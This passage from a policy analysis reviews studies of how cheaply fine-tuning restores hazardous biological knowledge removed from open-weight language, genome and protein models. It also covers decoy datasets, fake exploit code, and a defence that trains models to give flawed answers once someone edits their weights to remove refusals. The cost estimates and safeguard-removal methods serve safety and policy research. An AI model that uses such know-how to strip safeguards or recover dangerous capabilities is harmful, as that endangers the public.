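O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received all the data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used a small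 language model to check the documents flagged in the final phase and restore the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability from either filter.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on facts that relate to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves. A model can beat chance on this test without knowing the facts, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

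O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology documents, using about 300 million tokens in all. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once using a batch of text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which taught the filtered models no biology.

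The attack was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that this time covers all four fine-tuning runs and price a single run at about $50. If one run took the full 17 hours, it would cost $170 at the same rate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. These prices are for the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and complete recovery might take longer. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost, and that anyone able to run the first hundred almost certainly has the equipment and skill to continue.

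O'Brien and colleagues expected good fine-tuning data to be the harder thing for an attacker to get. The creators of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, so an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. This is an estimate, and they note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of fine-tuning on it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents their filters had removed.

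The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a document in the prompt can replace the missing training data without fine-tuning. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information.

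The result is less alarming than it may sound, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Someone who has already found the right paper can read it without a model. The model's help would matter more if it could combine many documents into something the reader could not work out alone, but this test did not examine that ability.

### Genome models and public viruses

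Evo 2 works like a language model but processes DNA instead of text. Its developers published the weights but trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Many of those genomes are in public databases. Two research groups used the 7-billion-parameter version to test how much leaving them out achieved.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval. One test measures perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting a sequence. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus (a group of closely related species) but held one species back. Within 50 steps, perplexity on that species fell to about the level of harmless DNA that Evo 2 had seen in training. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, a data-centre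 processor, and would cost less than $3 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

Recovery did not extend as well to more distant relatives. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus from one virus family, 1,000 training steps lowered perplexity on that genus by about 20%, but it remained higher than on harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

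In a second test, Wei and colleagues had Evo 2 rank mutations in viral proteins by their effect, then compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, or 28.9 processor-hours, raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But Wei and colleagues also got 0.159 without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity. The original model's internal activity also gave a correlation of up to 0.46 with the deadliness of influenza strains in mice, though they tested this on only 332 examples from one kind of virus. Evo 2 had apparently learned some relevant patterns from other organisms. Wei and colleagues call the mutation results modest and say that Evo 2's present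 abilities are not readily exploitable.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The first copy's median perplexity on the 110 training genomes fell from 3.84 to 2.16, so it had learned from them. On the 12 test genomes, its median perplexity fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. The control copy scored 3.73 on the test genomes, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant.

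Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, although it had never seen that virus. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for an existing specialised tool. Fine-tuning had restored some ability, but on this task the model added no risk beyond that of older technology. They did not test whether the model could generate viral sequences, and they lacked the computing power to use more than a version that reads much shorter stretches of DNA.

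Neither group could determine how much the filter had reduced Evo 2's ability, because they had no unfiltered copy to compare it with.

### Protein models with an unfiltered twin

Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training both versions themselves. They used the architecture of ESM-2, a model trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of almost 50 million sequences and others on filtered collections. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the total. The widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8%.

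The filters worked as long as nobody tampered with the models. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, while results for other proteins barely changed. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.

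Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and counted an ability as recovered once the model performed it as well as the unfiltered version. Guessing amino acids was the most expensive ability to restore, taking 12 to 20 processor-hours, or $47 to $79, for the largest model. Restoring the ability to rank mutations cost about $16 to $23 at the same prices. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The cost figures exclude finding suitable sequences, an omission Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data are public.

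The cost of recovery grew with model size, rising by a factor of 9 to 16 from 150 million to 650 million parameters and by a factor of 3 to 6 from 650 million to 3 billion. Each step made the model four to five times larger, so the cost grew faster than size in the first step and roughly in proportion to it in the second. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that much depends on this relationship, since a safeguard that costs $200 to undo on a small model might still be worthwhile on a very large one. But Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and the largest has 3 billion parameters, so extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger would be guesswork.

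### Fast recovery from a model that reveals nothing

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the absence of information from a model does not guarantee slow recovery. This counts against a natural explanation for the strength of filtering, that a model cannot quickly recover what it never learned. In the paper's counterexample, x is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is x. The model outputs a·x, where a is its only adjustable number. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer.

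The model's error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves a parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 1, it moves a from 0 to 1 in one step, and the model then gets every answer right.

A small change to the model can produce the opposite result. Suppose the output is a·b·x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, one step again restores the ability. If both numbers are 0, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent leaves the numbers unchanged. The two releases give identical outputs and reveal equally little, but this attack works only on the first.

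The same issue arises in large models, because developers can rewrite their weights without changing any output, and some versions learn faster than others. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a small language model and found that rewriting the weights cut the training needed to recover it from 280 steps to 25, though they made this comparison only once. They also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models, with three short runs of 293 updates for each version. On the questions used for training, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy, the filtered model 58.5%, and the filtered model with rewritten weights 69.3%. They could also rewrite the unfiltered model's weights so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one.

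Rosati and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written. On questions held back from training, the filtered model scored 45% as released and 54% after rewriting, while the unfiltered model scored 60%. Rewriting therefore closed more than half of the gap, but with three runs each, the remaining gap is uncertain. The runs were also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the narrower claim that their result limits what developers can certify and does not show that filtering is useless.

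An experiment measures only how hard misuse is with the fine-tuning method the researchers tried. If a more efficient method exists, an attacker needs less computing than the experiment suggests. The estimate of total effort can still be too low, because most of these studies don't count the attacker's time, skill and search for data.

### Why the findings differ

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard they tested, while Maiwald and colleagues say that it is not durable. Yet the computing cost of undoing it is similar in both studies, at roughly $50 to $200 for the language model and under $80 for the largest protein model. The two groups differ mainly in what they compare filtering with. Filtering lasts much longer than safeguards added after training, but anyone with the data and a little money can still undo it. The summary by Bengio, Clare and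 colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report* fits both findings. They consider filtering more robust than unlearning (training a finished model to lose a capability), which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse. But they describe safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

Some of the other differences come from how researchers score recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of language models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one three-thousandth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models, subjects and tasks. A model can probably predict medical text better by learning its vocabulary and style, whereas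 the exam questions in *Deep Ignorance* require particular facts.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence, which periodically trains the model to get worse at medical text while it learns everything else. The attack then needed about 2.1 million tokens to restore the model's ability to predict medical text, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Even after they continued the attack well past that point, the model did worse on medical questions than one with filtering alone.

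| Study | Model and what the filter removed | How the researchers scored recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters; documents related to biological threats | Multiple-choice questions | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens; roughly $50 to $200 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language model, about 1 billion parameters; medical documents | Prediction of medical text | Recovered after about 100,000 tokens |
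| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters; genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Prediction of a related species' genome; ranking of mutations | Under $3 for the first; about $116 for the second, to a modest level |
| Black and colleagues | Evo 2, as above | Prediction of new viral genomes; recognition of antibody escape | Slight recovery on both |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models, up to 3 billion parameters; all viral proteins and similar ones | Match with an unfiltered twin | Under $80 |

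Results can also depend on the choice of test within a single study. Wei and colleagues needed 40 times as much compute to improve the ranking of mutations as to improve the prediction of a related genome. In the protein models, however, the ability to rank mutations recovered first. A developer therefore can't assume that an easy test gives a lower limit on the compute needed to recover a harder ability.

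Another possible explanation is the breadth of the filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes a niche topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language. They count the Evo 2 results as a case of niche filtering. The later protein study is evidence against breadth as a full explanation, because Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein and its close relatives and still undid the filter for less than $80.

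Filters also differ in precision. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computing to match the medical performance of a document-filtered model, and 1/7,000 to match that of a token-filtered model. Two developers can therefore both report that they filtered their data and have done very different things. Casper and colleagues add that one filter proved ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

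Biological models may also be easier to repair for reasons unrelated to the filter. Related viruses share long stretches of sequence, so a model can learn about many of them from a few examples, as the experiments on closely related species suggest. Databases also store the sequences in a standard format, labeled by species, while text on a hazardous subject is more scattered and varies in quality. No study has tested this explanation by applying comparable filters and tests to biological and language models.

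### What this implies for publishing data

The studies measured the resources needed for fine-tuning when the data is already available. They did not measure the effect of publishing a dataset, so the following is an inference. An attacker who has the weights of a filtered model must find and prepare the missing data, then fine-tune the model on it. Publishing a curated dataset would remove most of the work of finding and preparing data, but would not reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning.

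Viral protein sequences are already public, so publishing another copy would change almost nothing. Filtering them out of a model's training data does little more than force an attacker to retrain the model. Retraining the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues tested cost under $80, though it also takes the time of someone who knows how to do it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise concludes that when the weights and data are both public, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

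The costs are different if the raw material is public but scattered. Suppose that assembling a good collection of documents costs $20,000, in line with the rough estimate by O'Brien and colleagues, and that fine-tuning costs $170. Publishing the finished collection would then remove more than 99% of an attacker's costs. The publisher may have compiled the documents for a good reason, such as testing safeguards, but the dataset would still make the weights more useful to an attacker. The attacker could also put the documents straight into a filtered model's prompt and avoid fine-tuning altogether.

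The $20,000 is the least reliable number in this calculation. Building WMDP involved writing test questions as well as collecting documents, and an attacker might manage with a smaller or messier collection. AI tools could also help with the searching and cleaning. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that hazardous material may take more expertise to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

Withholding training data should work best when the data are not public at all. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some virus families had little effect on the model's performance on others, which means its performance on each family depended on data from that family and not just on generalisation from others. They consider this encouraging for data access controls, such as the proposed access tiers for pathogen data. The weak transfer between genera in Evo 2 is consistent with their finding.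 These controls would still leave some gaps, because the original Evo 2 contained useful signals about viruses that its developers had excluded from its training data.

A developer may also want some users to have the ability that a filter removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a model trained with separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a module gives roughly the model that filtering would have produced, and supporting five combinations of abilities cost one-fifth as much as training five filtered models. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved researchers. If the module leaked, an attacker could presumably restore the ability without any data or fine-tuning, so the developer would have to guard it more closely than a dataset that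 anyone can reassemble from public sources.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has run a factorial experiment on weights, data and code, which would test every combination of the three. It would need eight groups of would-be attackers, one for each release set in the invented example. In the main attacks described here, the researchers had the weights, suitable data and working software, so they all belong in the group that has all three.

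The control runs give some hints about the other groups. In *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker with weights and code but no relevant data, represented by fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, achieved nothing. An attacker with data and code but no weights has to train from scratch. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest protein model took about 5,700 billion billion operations, which would cost roughly $19,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. An attacker who has the weights needs less than $80, so the weights save over 99% of the computing bill. The cost of retraining also limits what any safeguard on those weights can achieve, since nobody would pay more to undo it than to train the model again.

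The studies provide almost no evidence about code. The researchers were machine-learning specialists who could set up their own software, and no study compared people who had a ready-made pipeline with people who did not. Even RECLAIM, the earlier test of AI agents, did not compare different sets of artifacts on the same papers.

With all eight groups, researchers could test directly whether weights and data are complementary. They would compare the friction that data remove when the weights are public with the friction that data remove when they are not:

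[F(W) − F(W and D)] − [F(nothing) − F(D)].

A positive result means that the data reduce an attacker's friction more once the weights have been released. In the invented table, the result is (20 − 5) − (100 − 85) = 0. Many participants without the weights would never finish, so their friction could not be measured. Giving everyone the same budget and comparing the share who succeed in each group would be more practical. Researchers would need to repeat this with several budgets, since the result can change with the budget.

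Such an experiment need not involve anything dangerous. Two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and the other by Glarou and Jaggi, used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, and their filtered models would work here too. Researchers could randomly assign people with different levels of skill, or AI agents, to the eight packages of artifacts. They would choose several tests of recovery in advance, because results so far have depended a lot on which test was used. They would also have to record the hours that participants without the dataset spend finding and cleaning their own data, because no existing study has measured how much work this takes.

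## When an added artifact raises the cost of reuse

The proposed experiment gives out only good datasets, whereas real attackers have to find one among public files that may be broken, mislabelled or deliberately false. The proof that an extra artifact never raises an attacker's lowest cost assumed that attackers can recognise such files and ignore them at no cost. If they can't, publishing one more file can make their work harder.

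### Nine decoys

Suppose the attacker who starts from nothing has a budget of 10 person-weeks and can download both the weights (W) and the hazardous data (D). Writing the training pipeline takes 5 person-weeks. If the attacker also spends 2 person-weeks testing a dataset before relying on it, for example by fine-tuning a model on it and checking the answers, the total with one dataset is 7 person-weeks.

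Now someone publishes nine decoys, which are useless datasets that look exactly like the real one. The attacker tests the ten datasets in random order until one passes. The real dataset is equally likely to be in any position, so the average number of tests is (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5. Testing then takes 11 person-weeks on average and the whole project takes 16, which is well over budget. If a source that the attacker trusts labels the real dataset, one test is enough and the total returns to 7 person-weeks.

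As with the earlier dataset of unknown quality, F(R) doesn't rise. It stays at 5, the cost of the route through the real dataset, but the attacker doesn't know which dataset is real.

Luck can also make an attacker's spending differ widely from the average. A budget of 10 covers the pipeline and two tests, which would be enough for one attacker in five to find the real dataset. The decoys would deter an attacker who plans around the average, but not one willing to accept a one-in-five chance of success.

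Decoys can cancel the benefit an attacker gets from D, but an attacker who knows about them need not expect to do worse than if nobody had published a dataset. The attacker can ignore all ten datasets and assemble a new one in 15 person-weeks, which brings the total to 20, the same as if only W were public. Testing n identical-looking datasets takes n + 1 person-weeks on average, so if there are more than 14, assembling a new one takes less work.

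### Whether obstacles add up

The total of 16 is the effort of searching plus the effort of building. In *The Dataset Friction Framework*, Pidduck and Modigliani (2026) considered whether to sum obstacles this way. They work at ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre that publishes large datasets. They rate a dataset from 1 to 5 on six kinds of obstacle, such as finding it, getting access to it and understanding its licence. They leave open whether a user's experience depends on the sum of the obstacles or on the worst one, so they report six ratings instead of a total.

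In the decoy example, the effect on reuse depends on whether labour or time is scarce. One person working alone has to both test the datasets and write the pipeline, so a single decoy adds one person-week on average by raising the expected number of tests from 1 to 1.5. If one helper tests datasets while another writes the pipeline, a single decoy causes no delay, because testing takes at most 4 weeks and the pipeline takes 5. With nine decoys, the same pair would need 11.4 weeks on average instead of 5. Ten people testing at once would finish the search in 2 weeks but use 20 person-weeks of labour.

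Reducing other obstacles tends to help little when a user lacks the necessary skill. For example, someone who can't tell a working dataset from a useless one gains little from a cheaper pipeline. Pidduck and Modigliani likewise rate obstacles for a particular kind of user, because a researcher who writes code and an analyst who uses a web portal have different problems with the same data.

### Fake and broken exploit code

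Computer security provides a measured example. When a software flaw becomes known, people often publish exploits, programs that show how to take advantage of it. Security testers download many of these from GitHub, a code-sharing site that does not vet them. In *Beyond the Surface*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022) examined 47,285 GitHub repositories (project folders) that offered such exploits and found signs of code that attacks the person who runs it in 899 of them, or 1.9%. One supposed exploit for BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, installed malware on the tester's machine.

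The 1.9% figure comes from a 2023 revision. The original version gave 10.3%, and news stories repeated that figure, including Bitdefender's *Thousands of PoC exploits on GitHub are laced with malware, study shows*. In *SecurePoC*, a later study of 20,423 unique repositories, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) extrapolated from a sample to estimate that about 508, or 2.5%, were malicious. They consider this a lower bound.

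Public exploits that don't work are far more common than malicious ones. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 software flaws from public reports. They could reproduce only 42 (28%) directly, mainly because the reports were incomplete or the right software environment was hard to set up. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck, a security company that reviews public exploits by hand, has accepted about 45% of new exploits from GitHub in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. Most of the rejected repositories contain no exploit at all, and the next largest group is AI-generated fakes. Malicious code accounts for only a small share.

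These rates would lengthen an attacker's search less than the nine decoys do, because many of the exploits work and any one of them may be enough. If a share p of a large collection works, a person who picks at random needs 1/p tests on average to find one that works. A drop from 51% to 45% raises that from about 2.0 tests to 2.2. Even if each test took 2 person-weeks, as in the example, the extra work would be about half a person-week, since decoys add a lot of work only when working artifacts are rare.

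On 3 December 2025, a severe flaw called React2Shell became public in software that many websites use. Baines (2025), in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, reports that the first exploits were almost all useless AI output. The next afternoon, one developer published a working example, and others quickly built on it. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits and rejected 127. The fakes may have wasted people's time during the first day, but after that a searcher had about an even chance of picking an exploit that worked.

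### What makes searching cheaper

Reputation can take the place of the trusted label. Of the three most popular React2Shell exploits, one was among the earliest to appear and another was a set written by the person who discovered the flaw. But popularity alone is a weak guide. El Yadmani and colleagues found that stars, which users give to repositories they like, didn't distinguish malicious exploits from the rest, since at least three-quarters of each group had none. People can also buy or fake stars. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites a study by He and colleagues of 4.5 million suspected fakes.

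Shared reviews and tests are harder to fool, and they help anyone who uses them, including attackers. VulnCheck publishes its approved React2Shell exploits as a free list, so searchers don't have to sort through the rejects. El Yadmani and colleagues built a screening tool that flags the suspicious parts of a repository. The repositories they measured had a median of 414 lines of code to check, and the tool flagged a median of 2 items.

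AI assistance lowers the cost of each test. Dang and colleagues raised the share of flaws they could reproduce from 28% to 78.7% by combining information from several reports and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors. In the invented example, suppose that AI tools cut the testing of a dataset from 2 person-weeks to half a person-week. The expected totals, including 5 person-weeks for the pipeline, would change as follows:

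| Datasets that look alike, one of them real | Total if a test takes 2 person-weeks | Total if a test takes half a person-week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 7.75 |
| 20 | 20, because the attacker assembles its own data | 10.25 |

Faster tests put the project with nine decoys back within the budget of 10. It would now take 19 decoys, instead of 4, to push the average above 10. But AI also makes decoys easier to produce, as the flood of fake exploits shows, so it could help either side. If attackers had a label they trusted to identify the real artifact, they could ignore any number of decoys.

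How much effort a real attacker would put into testing depends heavily on the subject. A tester can often check an exploit by running it against a practice machine. Checking instructions for a chemical or biological procedure may require materials and a laboratory, and a failed attempt can be expensive. No study has measured how long attackers take to recognise a bad dataset for fine-tuning a model, so the 2 person-weeks in the example is an assumption.

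### Who else pays

An honest researcher would spend the same 11 person-weeks as an attacker testing decoys that look the same to both. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, close to their total for all of 2025. Detection engineers study exploits to write rules that spot attacks. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) warn that broken AI-generated exploits waste these engineers' time and create dangerous blind spots. Peterson adds that many commercial security products collect GitHub exploits as signs of risk without checking them.

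Even ordinary obstacles hinder many legitimate users. Pidduck and Modigliani analysed 18,556 requests for help with ECMWF's weather and climate data between January 2024 and May 2026. About 31% were about finding or understanding the data, and about 26% contained words such as "broken" or "failed". These categories overlap, and the keyword searches used to identify them are imprecise. One user had accepted the licence terms, a step the provider had added on purpose, but a software fault still locked them out.

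Pidduck and Modigliani call a deliberate obstacle "engineered friction" and an unintended defect "accidental friction." They defend some engineered friction, such as registration, as a way to keep a free service running, as long as the provider explains it. Decoys would also be engineered friction, but their publisher can't publicly explain which files are false without telling attackers too.

### A model with false answers built in

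A developer can instead put the decoys inside the model. People who have a model's weights can edit them so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that this edit will succeed and trains the model to give wrong answers once it has been made. These answers are fluent and confident but are meant to get one critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. Until someone edits the weights, the model should refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones as before.

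The training simulates the edit and teaches the model to produce false answers while the simulation is on. Other parts of the training keep the model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original model's when the simulation is off. In a second stage, a judge model sorts the answers into flawed and usable ones, and further training makes the flawed ones more likely.

To check that the simulation mattered, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to begin its responses with a harmless marker phrase. After training with the simulation, a real edit raised the probability of the phrase from 0.55% to 99.98%, whereas after training without it, the edit lowered the probability from 78.31% to 0.14%.

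He then tested the full defence on eight open-weight models from five families, using chemical and biological requests. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After the edit, between 51% and 90% of these models' answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 20%, half the required 40%.

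Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers behind these figures. An expert who rechecked a sample confirmed 86% of the flaws GPT-4.1 had flagged, excluding cases the expert couldn't decide, but also found flaws in many answers GPT-4.1 had passed. Correcting for these errors roughly halves the estimated gains, but they remain positive for the models the expert checked.

With Qwen3-14B, about nine answers in ten were flawed and nothing marked the good one, much like the ten datasets. Generating more answers takes very little effort, so the attacker's main work is checking them. From 64 answers per request, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of 24 test requests on Qwen3-14B, but for 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence therefore makes a single answer from Qwen3.5-27B unreliable but does little to stop an attacker willing to generate and check many. With a perfect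 checker for every critical detail, the rate on Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. It rose no further partly because the model never produced some of the correct details.

An attacker with another source of information is harder to mislead. When Russinovich trained the edited Qwen3-14B on unchecked answers from an unrelated model, its share of flawed answers fell from 83.4% to 29.5%. Training it on a deliberately false version of the same answers did not repair it. In a copy of the model that had no built-in defence, training on the false version raised the share of flawed answers from 20.4% to 84.0%. This is the closest thing to an experiment on a decoy dataset, and it suggests that an attacker who doesn't check the data may end up with a much worse model.

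The defence also has no effect on jailbreaking, which does not change the weights. The wrong answers it produces may themselves be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might be more hazardous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3% of the flawed outputs from undefended models. People who download an edited copy for innocent reasons could also get false answers stated confidently. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and thinks a release would need a clear warning to these users.

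### Replacing a model and adding one

If a developer publishes a model with this defence in place of the original, misuse may well become harder for an attacker who can't get the original elsewhere. But the developer has replaced one artifact with another instead of adding one, so this is not a counterexample to monotone friction.

If the original model is already public, adding the defended copy changes little, because an attacker can use the original. Russinovich therefore limits his claim to first releases and states that a public copy of the original makes the defence ineffective. The models he tested were all public already, so they only stood in for unreleased models. The same reasoning applies to other safeguarded copies, such as a model trained on filtered data and published alongside an unfiltered version.

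The extra copy could raise the attacker's expected effort if nobody could tell the two models apart. If each test took 2 person-weeks, the average search would take 3 person-weeks instead of 2. But a developer who wants honest users to choose the safeguarded model has to label it, and attackers can read the label too. If the developer publishes the safeguarded model first and the original later, friction falls with the second release, as the inequality implies. A leak of the original would have the same effect, so the defence lasts only as long as the developer can keep the original secret.

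## From one attacker's cost to the number of people able to misuse a model

Making misuse easier creates more opportunity for it only if the effort and expense fall below what some person stands to gain. Someone with no use for a dangerous capability won't build it, however easy that becomes.

Write Fᵢ(R) for the friction that actor i faces when the release set R is public, and gᵢ for the actor's expected gain. To put both in the same unit, let gᵢ be the largest number of person-weeks that the actor would be able and willing to spend on the project, given the chance that it fails. Misuse opportunity is then

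M(R) = the number of actors i for whom gᵢ > Fᵢ(R).

Suppose that enlarging the release set from R to R′ raises nobody's friction and changes nobody's expected gain. Anyone whose gain exceeded their friction under R is still in that position under R′, because their friction is the same or lower. Nobody drops out and others may join, so M(R′) ≥ M(R). The assumption about gains fails if attackers affect one another, for example by competing for the same money.

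### One artifact, four different effects

In the invented table of release sets, published training code (C) saves an attacker who starts from nothing 4 person-weeks, whatever else is public. Now imagine 10,000 potential attackers of this kind. Of these, 9,000 would spend up to 3 person-weeks on the project, 900 would spend up to 10, 90 up to 18, and 10 up to 50. The number of attackers that C adds depends on what the developer has already released:

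| Already public | Friction before and after adding C (person-weeks) | Attackers before and after adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, then 96 | 0, then 0 |
| Data (D) | 85, then 81 | 0, then 0 |
| Weights (W) | 20, then 16 | 10, then 100 |
| W and D | 5, then 1 | 1,000, then 10,000 |

Publishing the weights saves an attacker 80 person-weeks, far more than any other artifact, but on its own it enables only 10 more people to misuse the model. Publishing the data after the weights saves 15 person-weeks and enables another 990 people. In general, M rises by the number of people whose limits lie between the new friction and the old.

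A developer who knows only how much work an artifact saves can't tell how many attackers it will add. The fine-tuning experiments measured part of the friction, but not how many people would attempt misuse at each level of effort. M also gives everyone equal weight, though the ten people prepared to spend 50 person-weeks may be the most dangerous.

### How attackers differ

Real attackers differ in more than the time they would spend. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. Zhang makes finer distinctions, dividing five of the taxonomy's six attributes into five levels each and the sixth, infrastructure, into four, which allows 12,500 possible profiles. On the technical skill scale, people at the lowest level can write prompts in an existing interface, and those at the next can run their own copy of a model. Higher levels cover building tools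 around the model and changing its weights.

The scale for money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. A chatbot subscription falls in the lowest band, while buying a set of processors to fine-tune open weights falls between $50,000 and $1 million. The experiments in which fine-tuning cost less than $200 used processors rented by the hour. Renting is much cheaper but requires an account with a cloud company, which an attacker may want to avoid.

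Zhang based these bands on the costs of past attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A fall in the cost of misuse from $10 million to $1 million might therefore change nothing for groups like most of those in Europe, while a fall from $60,000 to $40,000 could matter a lot. But these figures show only what the plotters spent, and some plotters might have been able to raise more for a more promising plan.

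Patience varies just as widely. Zhang cites data on 272 terrorism cases in the United States, in which about 5% of the plotters planned for less than a day and one in five for no more than ten days, while a few plots took more than three years. Publishing something that shortens a project from a year to six months would make no difference to the people who act within days.

Two actors who could both be described as "moderately capable" can also benefit from different artifacts. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and can spend several months preparing. Another is a group of five criminals who have more money and better AI skills but know little about their targets and want a payoff within a week. A dataset of specialist knowledge would save the graduate little work, since the graduate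 already has that knowledge, but a similar dataset about the criminals' targets might save them a great deal.

The taxonomy leaves out fear of detection because it classifies what actors can do, not what they are willing to risk. Suppose misuse is worth 10 person-weeks of work to someone who would lose the equivalent of 40 if caught. Misusing a hosted model takes 1 week of work and carries a one-in-four chance of getting caught, so the work plus the expected loss is 1 + 10 = 11 weeks, and the person stays away. Running downloaded weights takes 5 weeks and carries a one-in-a-hundred chance, for a total of 5 + 0.4 = 5.4. This person would use the weights, although they take five times as much work. If the total for each route includes the expected penalty, the proof that friction is monotone still applies.

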